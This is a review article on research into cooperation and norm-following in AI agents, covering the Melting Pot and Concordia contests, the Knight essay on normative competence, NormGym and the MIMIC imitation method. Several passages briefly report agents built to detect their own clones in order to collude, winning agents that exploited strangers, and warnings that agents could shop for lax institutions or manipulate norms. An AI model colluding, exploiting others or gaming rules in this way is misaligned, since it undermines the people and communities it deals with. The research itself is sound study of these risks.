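- In Labor Collective Action, workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep working and leave the strike to others.
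- In State Formation, two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance.

Every team had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, a small open model that Google released in mid-2024 (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*). Teams wrote only the code around it, which could store memories, do calculations and determine what to ask the model. They did not know in advance which characters their agent would play or whom it would meet.

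The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. On a scale from 0 (each scenario's lowest possible score) to 1 (its highest), the average was 0.426. Only five entries clearly beat the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". The official ranking used Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses in pairwise comparisons, as in chess. The leading entry had 1,588 points and the baseline 1,477. On the usual Elo scale, the leader would outscore the baseline in about 65% of comparisons.

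The top five entries and the baseline then played one another. The winner, taehun_cgcal, had placed fourth in the first round. Its designer had instructed it to look for common ground among the other agents without neglecting its own profit. The first-round leader, in2ai_megamind, fell to last on Elo, below the baseline, though three other ranking methods put it fourth. Its drop suggests that success against the organisers' characters did not carry over well to stronger partners.

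Before the contest, the organisers tagged each substrate with the skills they expected it to require. The average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a substrate was tagged with persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The top entries differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion, and the lowest-scoring entries were notably weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. This skill is close to normative competence, the subject of Trivedi's later work.

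With only five substrates, it is hard to attribute these effects to particular skills. The organisers gave the persuasion tag to every substrate except Haggling, so that tag's effect is largely a comparison between Haggling and the other four. Only Reality Show had the convention-following tag, so a weakness with conventions is hard to distinguish from a weakness at that one game.

### How much the second contest fixed

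Three changes in Concordia address problems from Melting Pot. First, the organisers tried to choose scenarios in which an agent does well only if it finds mutual gains, whereas Melting Pot required only that cooperation and success be compatible. The organisers say that defecting in Concordia "typically" lowered an agent's score, so a lower score was not guaranteed. Second, each team submitted one agent for all five substrates, which made it harder to write separate rules for each. Third, Concordia used Elo ratings, which count wins but not their size, so a very high score in one scenario could no longer make up for several poor ones.

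The ranking still depended on each agent's own returns, and the organisers did not add a separate score for how its partners fared. Smith and colleagues compared several ranking methods, but these all combined the same individual scores in different ways.

Some teams also kept trying to find copies of their own agents. Secret AIgent was designed to detect its clones so that they could cooperate with one another. Sherlock tried to identify potential colluders and changed its strategy depending on whether it found any. Several teams reported much higher scores in development than in the final evaluation, which may mean they had overfitted their agents to the public scenarios.

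The results are also for only one small model from 2024, which sometimes lost track of the task or produced irrelevant text, so they provide little evidence of how well newer models cooperate. The contest used only 14 hidden scenarios, all in text.

### Later tests of the same problem

Newer tests of social behaviour still cite Melting Pot, including *M3-BENCH* (2026) and *OpenSocialJax* (2026). In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models, including members of the Gemini 3 family, on four classic dilemmas. All six consistently defected when the game was played only once. These games are much simpler than Concordia's, so the scores are not comparable.

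Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules of the games to see what would make self-interested agents cooperate. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. But if the players sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator gives that player 2, the defector is left with only 1. Cooperating then yields 2 whatever the other player does, so even a selfish player should cooperate.

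Similar contracts, and mediators that choose moves for the players, worked best in the experiments. Playing repeatedly with the same partner also helped, but much of the benefit disappeared when partners changed from round to round. That is discouraging because the contests' central question was how agents treat strangers. The results also suggest that the rules around the agents may matter as much as the agents' own cooperative ability, which both contests set out to measure.

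Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, raise a more basic objection to using language models in social simulations. They argue that a model trained to predict text has nothing to gain or lose from the interactions it describes, so it can imitate cooperation without facing the conflict of interest that makes cooperation difficult. They want researchers to use mixed-motive settings to train agents as well as to test them. Melting Pot's learning agents did train on rewards from the games, but Concordia's entrants could change only the code around an already trained model.

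Downes and colleagues' own experiment offers limited support. None of the 540 agents, drawn from three model families, adopted a free-riding strategy when asked how much they would take from a shared stock, whereas roughly 30% of people do in a related game. But a design fault meant that no agent's choices affected any other agent, so the agents could not free-ride on one another. The team acknowledges this and proposes repeating the experiment with a stock that can run out.

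## 2024–2026: Teaching AI agents to follow a community's norms

Both contests fixed the rules of each game and tested how agents behaved within them. Trivedi works with Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on how a group settles which behaviour to punish, and how an AI agent that joins the group could find out. The fullest statement of their view is *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The institute's symposium on AI and democratic freedoms accepted a preliminary version in November 2024, according to Trivedi's homepage. A month later, Trivedi co-presented a related NeurIPS tutorial, *Cross disciplinary Insights into Alignment in Humans and Machines*.

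### Why fixed values are not enough

The essay starts from a model of social order that Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast published in 2012. For most of human history, groups had no police, so ordinary members had to punish wrongdoers themselves by criticising them, refusing to deal with them or shutting them out. This deters people only if everyone punishes the same things, so a group needs a classification institution, a shared source that declares which behaviours are punishable. This can be a court, a chief or just a common understanding that newcomers learn by watching. Once members can predict which behaviours others will punish, self-interest is enough to make them avoid those behaviours.

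Companies plan to let AI agents run ordinary business for long stretches without supervision. Suppose an agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer, with instructions to consider price, quality and reliability. One supplier has won a small-claims judgment against the retailer and wants the money before it delivers the next order. A salesperson for another supplier insults a racial group, or a political party, in an email. The instructions don't settle either case. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell argue that democracy depends on many small decisions like these, because laws and court orders have little force if people keep doing business with those who ignore them. If agents that never punish violations replace people who do, firms have less reason to obey the law.

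Longer instructions would help only up to a point, because nobody can foresee every case. Laws have gaps too, and people fill them by asking how a court or their community would judge the matter now. The answer changes over time. The three authors therefore doubt that developers can train all the right values into a model in advance. They think methods such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles, are worth pursuing but incomplete. An agent also needs normative competence, which they define as the ability to detect social sanctions, trace them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust.

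Competence alone would not make an agent trustworthy, since a competent agent might break rules whenever it could get away with it. The essay therefore treats compliance as a separate property and gives each one a measure. An agent is competent to within ε if, across a range of possible communities,

value achieved by an agent that already knows the rules − value achieved by this agent ≤ ε

Sanction regret measures compliance. It counts the punishable actions an agent takes beyond those that occur when everyone follows the community's established pattern. Violations count even if nobody notices them, and later ones count for less. In an invented example, a fully informed agent would earn 100, while a newcomer earns 98 and secretly breaks five rules that the others keep. The newcomer falls short by 2 on competence, but its sanction regret is 5 before discounting.

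### What the essay proposes to build

Part of the research agenda is to develop agents that notice open sanctions, such as a revoked certificate, and quiet ones, such as a drop in orders. The agents would also need to predict how a community would judge an action before they take it, know whom to ask when unsure, and warn their owners about the likely social consequences of a decision.

The other part concerns institutions that software can consult, some of which could grow out of existing systems. Certificate authorities, which now verify the identity of websites, could also certify that an agent meets certain standards of behaviour. Reputation networks could record how agents have treated their trading partners.

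The main new proposal is the Model Specification Institution. People chosen by a democratic procedure, such as a citizens' assembly or a jury, would write the standards for an area of activity. The institution would turn these into labelled examples for training and run a service that agents could query before acting. Hard cases would go to a human jury, or to a model that predicts the jury's verdict and is regularly corrected using real verdicts. For instance, a retailers' association could set up an institution so that the agents of the association's members ignore political pressure when they choose suppliers. Unlike in current efforts to collect public input, AI developers would not pick the people who set the standards.

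The essay does not test such an institution. A predicted verdict could be wrong, and a jury that takes days would be of little use to an agent that has to act in seconds. The experimental support comes from two 2024 workshop papers, whose experiments are much simpler than the essay's scenarios.

### Two early experiments

*Altared Environments* (2024) used a version of Allelopathic Harvest, one of the Melting Pot games. Sixteen reinforcement-learning agents plant and eat berries of three colours. A berry is worth 2 points to an agent that prefers its colour and 1 point to any other agent. Berries ripen at a rate proportional to the share of the most common colour, so a field of one colour ripens three times as fast as an even mix. If agents eat whatever ripens, even those that prefer green earn more than twice as much from an all-red field as from an even mix. But planting earns nothing,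 so each agent has an incentive to leave it to others.

Agents can also zap one another, which costs the target 10 points. Half the agents preferred red and half green, and the researchers compared three sets of rules:

| Condition | Payoff for zapping | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Free sanctioning | None | No colour took over |
| Hidden rule | +10 if the target is not marked red, −10 if it is | Over 95% one colour, but several agents still planted other colours or none |
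| Altar | Same as the hidden rule | Over 95% one colour, with fewer such agents and the highest reward from berries |

The altar is a patch in the middle of the map that shows the approved colour. An agent that steps on it stores the colour in memory, but has to learn from experience what the colour means. Agents with an altar kept punishing free riders as training went on, while agents under the hidden rule largely stopped.

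The altar showed red throughout these experiments. Agents could therefore have learned to punish anyone who was not red without reading the altar, and it is unclear what they could learn from a constant signal that they could not learn from the rewards. Changing the colour between episodes would be a better test, which the paper suggests as future work. The environment also rewarded agents for punishing correctly, which removes the problem of why anyone would take the trouble to punish.

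In *Normative Modules* (2024), Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, including Trivedi and Gillian Hadfield, gave language-model agents the different task of working out which institution a group actually obeys. A newcomer, run on GPT-4 and instructed to be a good citizen, joins a farming village called Skymeadow, where one or more chieftains announce which of five fruits everyone should harvest. The other villagers follow fixed scripts and criticise anyone who harvests the wrong fruit.

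The normative module is extra code around the language model. For each action the newcomer is considering, it prompts the model to predict whether the community would criticise that action and whether each chieftain would. It then gives more weight to chieftains whose judgments match the community's. For example, if each mismatch halved a chieftain's weight, three mismatches would leave it with an eighth of its starting weight.

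In one experiment, a single chieftain told everyone to pick apples, and all the villagers ignored the advice. The newcomer with the module still picked apples fairly often when only one other villager was present, but almost never when there were five. A newcomer without the module continued to pick many even with five. In the other experiment, there were several chieftains, and the villagers all obeyed the same one. The newcomer with the module followed that chieftain at least 90% of the time in every setting, but the one without it often failed to settle on the right fruit, especially in small groups.

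Sarkar and colleagues ran each setting three times with GPT-4, an early model that newer ones have long surpassed. Because all the villagers harvested the same fruit, a newcomer that copied its neighbours would have done well in both experiments. The results therefore show that the module helped GPT-4 fit in, but not that GPT-4 needed to understand which chieftain was in charge. The game also did not model any benefit from harvesting the same fruit, and the villagers were only told that doing so was good for them.

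### Convenient institutions and unjust norms

Sarkar and colleagues warn that agents able to tell which institutions have authority might learn to choose particular institutions, or manipulate the system for antisocial purposes. The worry is reasonable, since the winning Melting Pot agents identified strangers in order to exploit them. The paper proposes only more research on alignment in such settings.

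The Knight essay has a partial answer. Sanction regret counts hidden violations, so it would expose an agent that was merely good at avoiding punishment, but only if someone could observe everything the agent did. The authors also expect governments to make some rules compulsory. But where joining an institution is voluntary, a retailer could pick the one with the loosest standards, and its agent would fully comply with them.

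A community's norms may be unjust. Hadfield and Weingast's model applies to any group with stable, coordinated punishment, including one that punishes people for helping a persecuted minority. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell therefore limit their goal to democratic orders, in which the highest institution respects everyone's equal worth and the members can change that institution. They also want agents to distinguish deliberate challenges to a norm from mistakes. They borrow Adam Smith's idea of an impartial spectator, an imagined fair-minded observer who judges whether conduct deserves blame, even if nobody would blame it.

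The formal measure does not capture Smith's distinction. It compares an agent's actions with the community's own classification, so an agent that broke an unjust rule on principle would score as less compliant. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which also calls for normatively competent agents, suggests adding models of contractualist reasoning, in which a rule is assessed by whether the people it affects could reasonably accept it. That would give an agent some basis for questioning a norm, but developers would have to build in a moral theory, which the Knight essay tries to avoid.

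### Written rules or learning on the spot

*Artificial Persons* (2026) is more optimistic about current training methods. It argues that leading language models already have considerable normative competence, because they can apply general commitments to particular situations and govern their behaviour by long constitutional documents. It uses "competence" to mean forming judgments and limiting one's actions in light of a wide range of moral norms. The Knight essay uses the word more narrowly, for the ability to learn a group's norms from its reactions, so a model could be competent in one sense but not the other.

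*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the narrower ability on much newer models than GPT-4. Trivedi was not an author, but Gillian Hadfield was one of the two senior authors, and the paper takes its account of normative competence from the Knight essay, which it dates to 2026. The agent enters a simulated place, such as a café, where six to ten agents are subject to an arbitrary rule, such as leaving by the left door or moving only on even-numbered turns. A red X briefly marks anyone who breaks it. After 200 steps, the agent has to complete new tasks without breaking the rule.

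Claude Opus 5 managed this in 55.3% of episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%. The best human performance was 88.0%, although this figure somewhat overstates how well people did because it uses the best result for each rule.

These results support part of each position. Models follow stated rules well, as *Artificial Persons* would predict, but often fail to infer rules from other people's behaviour. The results also strengthen the case for institutions that agents can query, since stating the rule improved GPT-5.6 Sol's performance by 47 percentage points.

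The models learned mainly from their own punishments, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others behave correctly. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol held on to a wrong belief through 173 unpunished moves that contradicted it, and gave it up only after it was penalized itself. By the essay's measure of competence, an agent that must break a rule to learn it can never match one that already knows the rule. Fine-tuning a small open model raised its success on unfamiliar rules from 0% to 13.7%, but did not make it noticeably better at learning from others.

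NormGym is a grid world with fixed rules, scripted residents and immediate public sanctions. Real disapproval is often delayed or ambiguous, which would make learning harder. But models have already learned many real norms from their training data, which could make those norms easier to follow than NormGym's deliberately arbitrary rules. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

Another advantage of setting rules in advance is that developers can check them before release, whereas nobody can verify beforehand what an agent will learn if it learns norms as it goes. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes how to turn norms into requirements with formal guarantees during development. Adapting to new users and situations while keeping those guarantees remains an unsolved problem, according to the paper.

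*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) rejects both approaches as ways of handing normative judgment to machines. It argues that systems built on optimisation cannot respond to norms at all, so people must remain accountable for what they do. This argument has little force against competence in the Knight essay's sense, since an optimiser can predict and avoid punishment. It is a better objection to the idea of a compliant agent, because sanction regret measures whether an agent follows the rules but not why. The Knight essay is compatible with keeping people accountable, since it does not treat agents as citizens with political views of their own.

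### Inner speech as a guide to behaviour

Scripted villagers don't imitate people well, because people often do different things in the same situation. Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, tried to build more realistic imitations, partly so that developers could test AI agents on them before releasing the agents among real people. NeurIPS accepted the paper as a Spotlight in 2025. Their method, MIMIC, learns from recordings of people, the kind of data that CrowdPlay collects. In the recordings used for this paper, people controlled a robot arm or played Overcooked, a two-player cooking game.

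Ordinary imitation learning predicts an action directly from the scene. MIMIC adds a step in between, which the paper calls inner speech:

p(action | scene) = Σ p(action | scene, speech) · p(speech | scene)

where the sum runs over possible speech. Suppose 60% of people intend to go left and do so 90% of the time, while the other 40% intend to go right and go left only 10% of the time. The overall chance of going left is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%. A model that learns only the 58% may switch between the two plans from one moment to the next. A model that also has the intention can stick to one.

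Nobody recorded what the people were thinking, so the researchers generated the speech afterwards:

1. GPT-4o, a model that handles images and text, looked at eight recordings at a time and described what was distinctive about each.
2. Another model, CLIP, converted each description into a list of numbers.
3. The agent learned to predict the recorded actions from the scene and this list.
4. A smaller network learned to produce similar lists from recent images, so that the agent could generate its own speech while acting.

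A user steers the agent by writing a description such as "grip the box from the right", which replaces the agent's initial speech. The agent can keep that instruction throughout or generate new speech at regular intervals.

The researchers compared MIMIC with an imitator that had the same design but no speech. The robot results below come from the settings that gave MIMIC its highest success rate in aligning a box and in stacking two boxes.

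| Task | Without speech | With speech |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning a box, success rate | 66% | 80% |
| Stacking two boxes, success rate | 49% | 61% |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room, joint reward | 115.8 | 151.8 |
| Overcooked, Asymmetric Advantages, joint reward | 215.8 | 227.6 |

In the alignment task, the most successful version of MIMIC varied its behavior less than the ordinary imitator did. A version tuned for variety was more varied and more successful than the imitator, but it succeeded only 72% of the time. In Overcooked, the partner was a computer model of a human player, so the results are not direct evidence of cooperation with people.

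Language seems to account for only part of the improvement. When Trivedi and colleagues replaced the speech with random numbers in the alignment task, the agent still did better than the ordinary imitator but worse than with real descriptions. The evidence for steering is also limited. GPT-4o gave the agent's behaviour about 4 out of 5 for matching the requested descriptions, but it had also written those descriptions.

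Trivedi and colleagues leave larger groups for future work, so MIMIC cannot yet replace the scripted communities in the norm experiments. They also warn that convincing imitations of people could help someone build deceptive agents, and recommend that agents imitating people disclose that they are artificial.

The February 2026 version of the paper lists Trivedi's affiliation as MIT. An archived copy of Trivedi's homepage from that month still lists the postdoctoral post in Hadfield-Menell's group, but there is no later official confirmation that Trivedi holds it.
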